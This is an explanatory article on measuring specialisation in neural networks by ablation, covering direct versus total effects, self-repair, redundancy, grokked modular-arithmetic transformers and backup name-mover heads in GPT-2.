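# Measuring specialisation by ablation when networks compensate for missing parts

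## What does it mean to measure specialisation by removing part of a network?

Researchers run ablation studies to find out what a part of a trained neural network is for. They switch off the part and measure which of the network's abilities get worse. Suppose a language model loses one component and can no longer add, but still writes decent French. The obvious conclusion is that the component has something to do with addition. If addition is the only ability that got worse, most people will go further and call it specialised for addition.

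Neuroscientists reasoned this way before artificial networks existed. They study brains with damage to one region, and if some behaviour fails, they assume that the region helped to produce it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on interpreting networks, treats ablation as the counterpart of these lesion studies. Ablation ought to be easier in artificial networks. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) explains that technical limits make it hard to silence a single neuron in a living brain, whereas in an artificial network a researcher can silence any neuron and then record the activity of all the others.

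When one part of a network is removed, the others may compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated middle layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters, and changes in later layers restored about 70% of what the answer's score had lost. Measuring only the final output would therefore capture only the remaining 30%. Small networks trained on one exact task, such as addition modulo a prime, often look more neatly specialised under ablation, but it isn't clear whether they are or whether compensation hides more of the specialisation in the language model.

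### The parts of a language model

A neuron in an artificial network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The output is called the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, which stack many layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head can move information from a name near the start of a sentence to the end. The MLP layer is a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

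A running sum connects these parts. For every position, the transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that starts as a representation of the token. Each head and each MLP layer computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to the sum. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls this sum the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, it equals the starting vector plus all the outputs that the heads and MLP layers have added at that position.

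Two steps then turn the sum into a prediction. Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its own size, which keeps the numbers in a standard range. A final matrix converts the result into one score per token in the vocabulary, the logit, and a standard function (softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum and the matrix is linear, the logit of the correct answer also splits into a sum:

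logit of the answer = (1/σ) × (contribution of unit 1 + contribution of unit 2 + …)

σ is the divisor from the normalisation step. A unit is any part that a researcher can remove separately: a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a direction in the activations (often called a feature). The split is exact only while σ stays fixed, but σ depends on the whole vector.

### What goes in the unit's place

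An ablation, or knockout, replaces a unit's output during a run rather than deleting the unit, because the rest of the network still has to receive a vector of the right length. The experimenter must choose the replacement. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the unit's average output over a reference set of inputs; Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation uses the unit's output on another, randomly drawn input.

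Zero is the simplest replacement for a unit's output, but also the most doubtful. There is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a unit, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges about its own use of the method. Every later unit takes the running sum as input, so setting one unit's contribution to zero can push later units into a range they don't normally encounter. Ablating an irrelevant unit can then break a relevant one. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the intuition for calling zero ablation the more aggressive method. In its experiments, zero ablation required keeping more of the network to preserve good performance.

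Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a useful way to see how much the choice of replacement value matters. They take pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. They then place every replacement value on a scale where +1 is the unit's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where the unit's activation no longer distinguishes the two statements.

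For example, a neuron might have activation 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Replacing its activation with 3, the midpoint, removes the signal. Replacing it with 0 puts it 3 below the midpoint, three times as far as the false statement does. If the neuron averages 5 over the reference set, mean ablation puts it 2 above the midpoint, which strengthens the signal for "true". On this account, a researcher who reports any of these interventions as "we removed the neuron" has changed the signal by an unmeasured amount.

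Resample ablation uses values that the unit produces on other inputs, but its results are noisy because they depend on which input is drawn. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts. The ablated layer's own contribution fell to roughly zero on average, but it varied a good deal between single draws.

### Direct and total effect

There are two ways of asking how much a unit matters to an answer, and they need not agree.

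We first record every unit's output during an ordinary run. We then replace one unit's output while holding all the others at their recorded values. The resulting drop in the answer's logit is the unit's direct effect, or what its output adds by itself. If we replace the same output but let everything later in the network recompute, the drop is the total effect. A knockout measures this total effect, or "damage" in everyday language.

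Suppose a network has three units, A, B and C, and no normalisation. A contributes 3 to the answer's logit and B contributes 1. C comes last, takes the sum of A's and B's outputs as its input, and contributes 1, so the logit is 5. If we zero-ablate A while holding the outputs of B and C fixed, the logit falls to 2, so A's direct effect is 3.

The total effect depends on the rule by which C turns its input into its output, which we can't determine from the ordinary run. The three rules below all give 1 in the intact network.

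| Rule for C's contribution | C after A is gone | Logit after A is gone | Damage (total effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 minus half of (A + B) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| A quarter of (A + B) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

With the first rule, C does not react, and the damage equals the direct effect. With the second, C's contribution grows when A is removed and covers half the loss. With the third, C depended on A for its own contribution, so the knockout does more damage than A's direct effect. The two measures agree only if later units don't react or their reactions happen to cancel out. In a real transformer, the normalisation step also counts as a reaction, because removing A changes the divisor σ and so rescales every other unit's contribution.

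The third rule, which most people would expect, is that the damage from ablating a layer should be at least as large as the layer's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues reasoned that ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap in the other direction. In their example a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Ablate it and the logit drops by only 0.2. Later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. The hidden fraction, meaning the share of the direct effect that never appears as damage, is then 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. In the table it is 50% for the second rule. (They use resample ablation, where strictly the replacement has a direct effect of its own. An output from an unrelated prompt contributes close to nothing to the right answer, so they usually leave it out.)

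This comparison doesn't apply to a head that only prepares input for a later unit. Such a head may write nothing useful to the logit itself, so its direct effect is about zero even if its total effect is large, and a hidden fraction for it has no meaning.

### A score for specialisation

Measuring specialisation by ablation requires comparing the damage on at least two tasks. Béna and Goodman (2021) made this comparison in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, using a network they built for the purpose. The network had two halves of 100 neurons each, with dense connections within each half and a limited number between them. Each half received its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and the other even. It is therefore enough for each half to recognise its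 own digit and receive one bit from the other half indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

For each half they computed a measure M of how strongly it was tied to each digit, and then a score:

specialisation = (M for its own digit − M for the other digit) / (M for its own digit + M for the other digit)

A score of 1 means the half is tied only to its own digit, −1 means it is tied only to the other digit, and 0 means it is tied equally to both.

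The formula also works with knockout damage. Suppose ablating an attention head lowers the answer's logit by 3 on addition problems and by 1 on spelling problems. The head's specialisation for addition is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. If the logit had not dropped on spelling problems, the score would be 1. The score stays between −1 and 1 as long as neither drop is negative.

Dividing by the sum discards the size of the damage. A head with damages of 0.03 and 0.01 also scores 0.5, though removing it barely affects either task. Similarly, Béna and Goodman point out that a half that did both tasks perfectly would score zero, the same as one that did both badly, and they leave open whether the two should score the same. Their raw numbers showed that this problem did not arise in their data.

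None of their three measures in 2021 simply removed part of the network. For the first, they passed each half's output through a five-neuron bottleneck, retrained only the connections after it to name one of the digits, and used the resulting accuracy as the measure. For the second, they searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best recognised a given digit and counted how many were in each half. For the third, they used correlation to measure how similar a half's activity stayed when they held one digit fixed and varied the other.

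Béna and Goodman varied the fraction of possible connections between the two halves from all of them down to one in each direction. They measured the separation with a standard modularity index, Q, which runs from 0 to 0.5 for two equal halves. All three measures of specialisation rose as the connections became sparser, but the bottleneck and correlation measures changed little until Q passed 0.49, which means fewer than about 100 of 10,000 possible connections each way. The weight-mask measure began to rise earlier, but rose substantially only from about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35 could therefore show almost no specialisation, even though its wiring would ordinarily count as modular. Béna and Goodman caution that the halves needed to exchange only one bit, and that the threshold might be different for a task that requires more communication.

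Béna and Goodman's follow-up, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), did include a knockout. They froze the trained network, trained a new readout to name the digits from the states of both modules together, and then blanked out one module. As they describe it, the surviving module has already finished computing by then, so it cannot react. Ablating a head halfway up a transformer is different because many layers still have to run and can react to the change.

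They also changed the score. They first rescaled each measure so that chance performance counts as 0 and perfect performance as 1, then defined a module's specialisation as the difference between its two values. Because this difference is not divided by the sum, the score keeps some information about the size of the values. The main finding held up. They also found that modules specialised more when neurons or connections were scarce, and less when one digit gave away information about the other. Specialisation also changed during a single run, and with plentiful connections it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. A score therefore describes a network at a particular moment in its computation, which is easy to forget when a paper reports one number per unit.

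### What people infer from a knockout

A part's activity, like its wiring, may not settle what the part does. Barrett and colleagues review the evidence on image classifiers, where many neurons respond mainly to one class of picture. When researchers ablated single neurons, most had little impact, and a neuron's selectivity had little to do with how far accuracy fell. A later study looked at the worst-hit class instead of overall accuracy and found a weak relationship (a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude). Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many seemed not to matter.

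This is a good reason to prefer knockouts to activity recordings, but also a reason to interpret knockouts carefully. If removing a neuron seemed not to matter, its response may be a by-product that contributes nothing, or the neuron may contribute and something else compensated for its removal.

Measuring specialisation by ablation means inferring that X is specialised for task A because removing X hurts only A. Béna and Goodman (2025) make this inference a definition, calling a module specialised on a digit if ablating it critically impairs recognition of that digit but not of the other. If A collapses without X, it is fairly safe to conclude that X had some bearing on A, unless a clumsy ablation accidentally broke a later unit. But to conclude that X does nothing for task B, a researcher has to assume that any contribution to B would have shown up as damage, and under the second rule in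 the table above, half of that contribution would not.

The companion inference goes from "removing X hurts nothing" to "X does nothing", and it needs the same assumption to hold for every task at once. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this assumption can fail completely, because a unit that acts only when another one is missing can be indistinguishable from a unit that never does anything while the network is intact.

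Neuroscientists have long faced a version of this problem. They tried to guard against it with the double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs function A but not function B, and another impairs B but not A. This is better evidence than a single lesion, but Béna and Goodman cite work arguing that double dissociations can also mislead when each relies on lesions made one at a time.

### Redundancy and self-repair

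Ablating a unit can have little or no effect on a network's output for two reasons, which are hard to tell apart from the output alone. Under redundancy, several units carry the same information or do the same work, so the remaining units are enough and need not change. Under self-repair, later units change their contribution after the ablation, which offsets part of the loss.

Two more toy networks show that different mechanisms can produce the same ablation results. In the first, A and B both pass on the same fact, and C adds 3 to the answer's logit if it receives that fact from at least one of them. In the second, A adds 3 by itself, and B adds 3 only when A is not working. Researchers call this kind of component a backup. In both networks, the logit stays at 3 if we ablate either A or B alone, and falls to 0 if we ablate both. We therefore can't distinguish the two networks by ablating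 A and B, whether singly or jointly.

Removing A leaves the outputs of B and C unchanged in the redundant network, but raises B's output from 0 to 3 in the self-repairing one. A's direct effect is 3 in the self-repairing network and zero in the redundant one, where A only supplies C. Comparing direct effect with damage therefore reveals the backup but misses the redundancy. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this failure to the method's underlying idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, a definition that neither of two causes meets when each is sufficient.

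Whether redundancy shows up can also depend on the metric. If A and B each add 3 directly to the answer's logit and the nearest rival token has a logit of 2, removing either one lowers the answer's logit by 3 but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the model still answers correctly.

Self-repair can happen without any part of the network detecting the damage and responding to it, although the word "repair" suggests otherwise. The weights stay fixed throughout the run, and C in the earlier table follows the same rule, 3 minus half of its input, before and after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what is called self-repair occurs because a unit that already counteracted A in the intact network does so less when there is less to counteract.

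## How clean are knockout results in small networks trained on algorithms?

Some of the cleanest ablation results come from networks trained on a single arithmetic task. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a transformer that adds modulo 113 and traced nearly all of its ability to five components of the computation. The network does no better than guessing without those five, and very slightly better than normal without everything else, so the knockout results seem unlikely to be misleading here.

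The results are sound, and knockouts tend to be cleaner in small networks. But they look clean partly because of which components the researchers removed and where in the network those components were. Other small networks have so much spare capacity that removing a single component has almost no measurable effect.

### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. There are 12,769 possible pairs (a, b). Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network reads a, b and an equals sign, where it produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer c. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and lacks LayerNorm, the normalisation step in ordinary transformers. Early in training it gets the training pairs right and nearly all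 the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbs to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The network adds numbers by rotation, as on a clock. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock because the hand turns 9/12 of a circle, then another 5/12, and a full turn changes nothing. The network uses several circles at once, each with 113 marks instead of 12. On the circle of frequency k, adding 1 turns the hand by k/113 of a full turn, so the number a is at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113.

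The computation takes four steps:

1. The embedding matrix, which turns each token into its starting vector, represents a by the coordinates of its hand, cos(w_k·a) and sin(w_k·a), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these into the coordinates of the summed angle, w_k(a+b). If α is the angle for a and β the angle for b, the school identities for this are cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.
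3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b))cos(w_k·c) + sin(w_k(a+b))sin(w_k·c). The terms in c are fixed numbers that the weights can store, so this step needs only multiplication by constants and addition.
4. The output weights add up these waves over the frequencies in use, and the total is the logit of c.

Each wave reaches 1 only at the right answer, but a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score. On frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 on frequency 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high on both (0.994 and 0.961), but its score on frequency 52 is clearly negative. A handful of frequencies is enough to put the right answer far ahead of every other.

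This network relies on five of the 56 distinct frequencies available: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, account for almost all of the matrix from the neurons to the logits.

They then tried to describe each neuron's activation with a formula containing only one of the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the formula explained more than 85% of the variance. In this sense, most of the neurons each specialise in one frequency.

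### What the ablations showed

Nanda and colleagues measured damage by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. A perfect network has a loss of 0. One that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

| Intervention | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
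| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten key directions in the MLP activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten key directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, and removing all five reduced the network to chance. Removing any other single frequency did no harm, and removing all the non-key frequencies at once lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten key directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability.

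Nanda and colleagues repeated the main test on four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network had only three or four key frequencies, and these varied from network to network. As in the first network, removing the key frequencies raised the loss, here to between 6.5 and 11, and removing the others lowered it.

These results are about as strong as ablation evidence gets. The specific algorithm Nanda and colleagues had in mind predicted which cuts would ruin performance and which would be harmless, and the two groups of cuts differ in loss by a factor of more than ten million.

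### What helps the results look clean

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm first and then chose units to match it. A frequency is a direction in the activations, or a wave in the logits, and nobody would think of removing one without already knowing that the network computes with waves. Researchers usually ablate neurons and heads, which look less cleanly specialised here. Two of the four heads deal mostly with one frequency each. The other two together carry all five, and their output matrices are almost identical, so knocking out either one should affect every frequency.

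Knocking out a frequency differs from knocking out a neuron, because many neurons can share a frequency. In this network, 44 neurons share frequency 14. If they contributed equally, removing one would take away about 2% of that wave and leave the other 43 producing it. So a network can depend completely on a small set of frequencies but hardly at all on any single neuron. None of the ablations in the table removes a neuron by itself.

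Where the ablation happens matters as much as which unit is ablated. Nanda and colleagues ablated a frequency in the logits by splitting the finished logits for all pairs of inputs into waves and deleting one. No part of the network runs after the logits, so nothing can compensate, and the direct effect equals the total effect. The ablation of the ten key directions happens only slightly earlier, at the MLP activations. Only a fixed matrix follows them, and the network has no LayerNorm (one source of self-repair in larger models), so removing one contribution doesn't rescale the others. These experiments could not have detected self-repair even if the network were capable of it.

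One ablation, zeroing the attention heads, came earlier in the network. It raised the loss to 24.3, although the whole MLP layer still ran afterwards and could in principle have made up for some of the damage. But a and b reach the equals sign, where the network gives its answer, only through the heads, so without them the MLP layer has no information about a or b. The loss was also far higher than an even guess would give, so the damaged network was confidently wrong, perhaps partly because zero ablation is so abrupt.

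The baseline loss is also tiny. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means the network gives the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%, so the 70% improvement is a change of less than two ten-millionths. Harms can also be tiny in absolute terms. When Nanda and colleagues zeroed the connection that carries the residual stream past the MLP layer, the loss nearly quadrupled, to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, while accuracy stayed the same. They acknowledge that this is a significant increase, but they set the connection aside because the baseline is so small. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the algorithm, but someone asking whether a part has any effect at all would have to count the increase.

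Whether each key frequency looks necessary also depends on the metric. In the idealised algorithm, all five waves peak at the right answer, so after one frequency is removed, the other four still give that answer the highest total, but by a smaller margin. Each frequency can therefore look necessary by loss and partly redundant by accuracy. The real network departs a little from the ideal (the five waves explain 95% of the variance in its logits), so removing a frequency could make some answers wrong.

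These knockouts also don't yield a specialisation score that compares damage across tasks, because the network has only one task. They show which parts the network needs. People who call its neurons specialised mean that each neuron handles one frequency, a part of the network's method that only the analysis revealed.

The results also depend on when in training researchers make the cut. Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies at different stages and measured the loss on the training pairs. During the first 1,400 passes the cut did little, because the network had memorised the pairs and wasn't using those frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400 the same cut did more and more damage, as the Fourier method formed alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, cleared the memorised answers away only after that, so the clean results apply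 to a network that has finished this process.

### Eight heads for a job that one can do

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) provides a contrary case in another small transformer, which had two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Each input consisted of a picture of a handwritten character, its label, a second picture, its label, and a query picture that matched one of the two. The network had to give the matching picture's label. The researchers reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so the network had to read them from the input rather than memorise them.

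The trained network solved the task with induction heads and was right 99.99% of the time. A head in the first layer copies information about each picture into the position of the label that follows it. An induction head in the second layer then attends from the query picture to the label whose stored picture matches, and copies that label to the output.

All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Singh and colleagues ablated them one at a time, and for seven of the eight the effect on accuracy was almost too small to see. The exception was the strongest, Head 3, and even its removal cost only one or two percentage points. (They give the drop as 1% in one place and the remaining accuracy as about 98% in another.)

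Then they did the reverse and switched off every second-layer head except one. Head 3 alone reached about 98% accuracy, and several others also did well. How accurate each head was closely tracked how strongly it attended to the correct label rather than the wrong one, a relationship the single knockouts had barely shown. With Head 3 removed, the seven weaker heads together were about as accurate as Head 3 alone.

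A researcher with only the knockout results would probably have concluded that seven of these heads do nothing. Singh and colleagues warn that knockouts alone can lead people to dismiss parts that do perform the function.

Self-repair by later heads can't explain the result, because all eight heads are in the last layer and none receives another's output. Redundancy is the simpler explanation. Accuracy doesn't reveal it here because the correct label usually still ranks first after one head is removed.

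The network develops spare heads even though one second-layer head is enough to learn the task. Singh and colleagues retrained the network eight times, each time with a single second-layer head active from the start, and every version learned the task almost perfectly, only somewhat more slowly. The redundancy appeared even though they hadn't used dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units and so encourages a network to spread its work. It extends to the first layer, where three heads copy information from the previous position and each can support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

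Their network is small and has one exactly defined task, though unlike modular addition, the task isn't arithmetic and its inputs come from an image encoder. The knockouts still weren't clean, which suggests that small size and a narrow task aren't enough to make them so.

### Subtraction is messier than addition

Ablation results can become less clean when the task changes from addition to subtraction. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers without LayerNorm on several operations modulo 97. The ablation results for addition and subtraction differed, although the embeddings looked similar, with a few strong frequencies. In principle, subtraction should work just like addition, with the rotation for b reversed.

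Furuta and colleagues found what they call dependent frequencies in the subtraction network, but none in the addition network. These frequencies are too weak to count as key frequencies, but removing one still raises the loss. An increase of 10⁻⁹ was enough to qualify, so the number of dependent frequencies is a poor measure of how much they matter. For a better test, they split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and a remainder that the frequency components don't capture, and then removed these in different combinations.

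| Left in the logits | Loss, addition | Loss, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies and remainder | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies only | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Everything except key frequencies | 5.4 | 21.9 |

The addition column repeats the earlier result. The key frequencies are sufficient, and keeping only them halves the loss. In subtraction the key frequencies are just as necessary, but keeping only them raises the loss to 0.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 49% for the right answer.

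Most of this damage comes from removing the remainder, not the dependent frequencies. Removing all the non-key frequencies while keeping the remainder multiplies the loss by 40, to only about five millionths. Removing the remainder raises the loss to 0.56. So the subtraction network depends heavily on the remainder, which the list of frequencies leaves out. A researcher who ablated only single frequencies would find the key ones, see small effects elsewhere, and think the account was nearly complete.

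The network uses all frequencies about equally for multiplication, so there is no short list of them to remove. The oddities of subtraction seem to depend at least partly on how the network learned the operation. When Furuta and colleagues trained one network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, the strengths of the waves in its logits followed the same pattern for addition and subtraction.

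### Training changes how much is spare

The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained varied in how many key frequencies they used. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, used only two. Networks trained with dropout used between five and nine, and their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this is partly because dropout requires redundancy, though they also suspect that these networks hadn't trained for long enough.

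He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe a network whose computation is spread as widely as possible. They trained a network of 512 neurons, with no attention heads, to add modulo 23, where only 11 distinct frequencies exist. Nearly every neuron settled on a single frequency, so it would look specialised in isolation. But together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies, and their weights were similar in size, so no neuron dominated.

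He and colleagues compare the result to a majority vote. Each neuron adds a wave that peaks at the right answer, plus two unwanted waves whose position depends on the neuron's phase, meaning how far its wave is shifted along the number line. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted waves cancel and the useful ones add up. For inputs x and y, this leaves a high peak at x + y and two lower false peaks at 2x and 2y.

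We can use their formula for an idealised version of this network to calculate the effect of a knockout. If each frequency can contribute at most 1 to an answer, the right answer for two different inputs leads the nearest false peak by 23/8, or 2.875. Deleting one frequency, with all of its 46 or 47 neurons, reduces this lead by at most 0.5, so the network would still answer every problem correctly. Deleting a single neuron would matter far less. This assumes a perfectly even spread of frequencies and phases, which a trained network only approximates. But it shows that a network can consist of sharply tuned neurons that all contribute to its answers, and still barely respond to single knockouts.

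The networks of Nanda and He differ in size, architecture and modulus, so comparing them can't tell us why one concentrates its work and the other spreads it. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, changed only the learning method. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each to add modulo 31, which has 15 distinct frequencies. Their reference networks used a standard method, backpropagation with the Adam optimiser and weight decay. With this method, some neurons receive much weaker learning signals than others. Weight decay shrinks these neurons' output weights faster than learning can build them up, and about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up almost unused.

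In the comparison networks, Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signals so that every neuron in that layer received a signal of the same size, a method they call credit equalisation. Almost all the neurons stayed in use, and accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. In their checks, they found the same Fourier method in both kinds of network.

They ranked the 15 frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, then either removed the strongest or kept only those. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs, averaged over five runs. Guessing would score about 3%.

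| Number of strongest frequencies | Removed: reference | Removed: equalised | Kept alone: reference | Kept alone: equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 91% | 23% | 14% |
| 4 | 44% | 73% | 57% | 42% |
| 6 | 19% | 46% | 86% | 69% |
| 8 | 6% | 23% | 97% | 86% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 100% | 93% |

Removing the four strongest frequencies cuts the reference network to 44% but leaves the equalised network at 73%. Keeping only those four gives the equalised network just 42%, so it does better without them than with them alone. The ranking is still informative in both networks, because removing four frequencies at random does less harm, leaving 83% and 87%. But judging the importance of frequencies by knocking out a few would give quite different answers for the two networks, even though they use the same method for the same task. Even the reference network is less tidy than Nanda's, since it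 needs about half of the available frequencies to work well.

Neuron knockouts changed in a similar way. Sager and colleagues removed each neuron in turn, recorded how much the correct answer's logit changed, and calculated how evenly this damage was spread:

participation = (sum of the damages)² / (number of neurons × sum of the squared damages)

The value is 1 if every neuron matters equally, and 1/256 if only one of the 256 matters. It rose from 0.42 in the reference networks to 0.80 in the equalised ones. When the next neuron removed was always the one whose absence hurt most, accuracy fell below 50% after 61 removals in the equalised network, compared with 23 in the reference network.

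The equalised neurons were also more sharply tuned. On average, 88% of the power in a neuron's input weights lay at its strongest frequency, up from 67%. Their tuning would suggest that they were more specialised, even though the network had fewer neurons it couldn't do without.

Sager and colleagues also brought about the change in a reference network that had already learned to add, by switching on credit equalisation and continuing to train it on the same task. Within 300 passes its output weights were spread almost evenly over the neurons, and with further training the participation of its knockout damage rose from 0.40 to 0.72. Accuracy stayed above 98% throughout. Knockout studies before and after the switch would give different results for how much the network depends on particular neurons, even though it was adding by the same method.

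## How much of a knockout's damage do language models hide?

A few years before anyone measured self-repair, researchers found that language models could work without many of their attention heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of one head at a time to zero in a transformer that translates English into French. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Of the 96 heads in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence, only eight made a statistically significant difference to the score when removed, and removing four of those eight raised it.

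Michel and colleagues also removed many heads together. They ranked all the heads by how sensitive the loss was to each, then removed them cumulatively, starting with the lowest-ranked. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could lose about 40%. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. A head that seems dispensable when removed alone may therefore be dispensable only while most of the others are in place.

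The encoder tolerated the loss of heads better than the model as a whole, and the model still scored around 30 with a fifth of the encoder's heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found a similar tolerance in an English–Russian model, which lost only 0.15 BLEU when they pruned 38 of its 48 encoder heads. The specialised heads, many with recognisable linguistic roles, were the last to be pruned.

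The translation scores in these results can't show whether the remaining heads carried on as before or changed what they were doing. People usually read the results as evidence of redundancy, however, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still cites both for that purpose. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be part of the reason a model can lose a head with so little loss in performance. Testing this requires knowing what the head contributed before its removal.

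### From damage to a hidden fraction

Rushing and Nanda compute self-repair from two changes that a single ablation produces:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the unit's direct effect

Both changes are normally negative, so the earlier example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and damage of 0.2 gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or a hidden fraction of 60%. If the replacement output contributes nothing to the answer, the calculation simplifies to:

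hidden fraction = 1 − damage / direct effect

At 0, the whole direct effect appears as damage, and at 1, none of it does. A value above 1 means that the answer's logit rises when the head is ablated, because changes in the rest of the network more than compensate for the loss. A value below 0 means that the damage exceeds the direct effect, usually because later units depended on the head's output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair.

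The hidden fraction does not capture every reason the pruned heads looked dispensable. Removing a head can lower the right answer's logit by the head's full direct effect, giving a hidden fraction of zero, and still leave the translation unchanged.

### A task with known backup heads

The best-documented case of hidden damage comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how it finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They measured performance by the margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average margin was 3.56, and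 the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

The model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced most of the model's performance to 26 heads that carry out roughly this procedure. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Others, the S-inhibition heads, use this signal to steer later heads away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name into the prediction.

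Wang and colleagues tested the copying directly. They fed the representation of a name through each name mover's output weights and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The model also has two negative name movers, which attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits.

They knocked out a head by replacing its output with an average. Every sentence in this task repeats one name, so a head's average output over these sentences would still carry the information that there is a duplicate. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, which have the same grammar but no right answer. With these knockouts, they found heads that normally don't move the right name to the output but start to do so when the regular name movers are knocked out. They called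 these heads backup name movers.

Gong and colleagues have since measured how much damage compensation hides. They used a single sentence template, on which the intact margin is 2.57 rather than 3.56, and replaced the heads' outputs with zeros rather than averages. Removing all three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28. They also broke the margin down into direct contributions before and after the removal. In the table, the row for everything else is the margin minus the heads' contributions.

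| Contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

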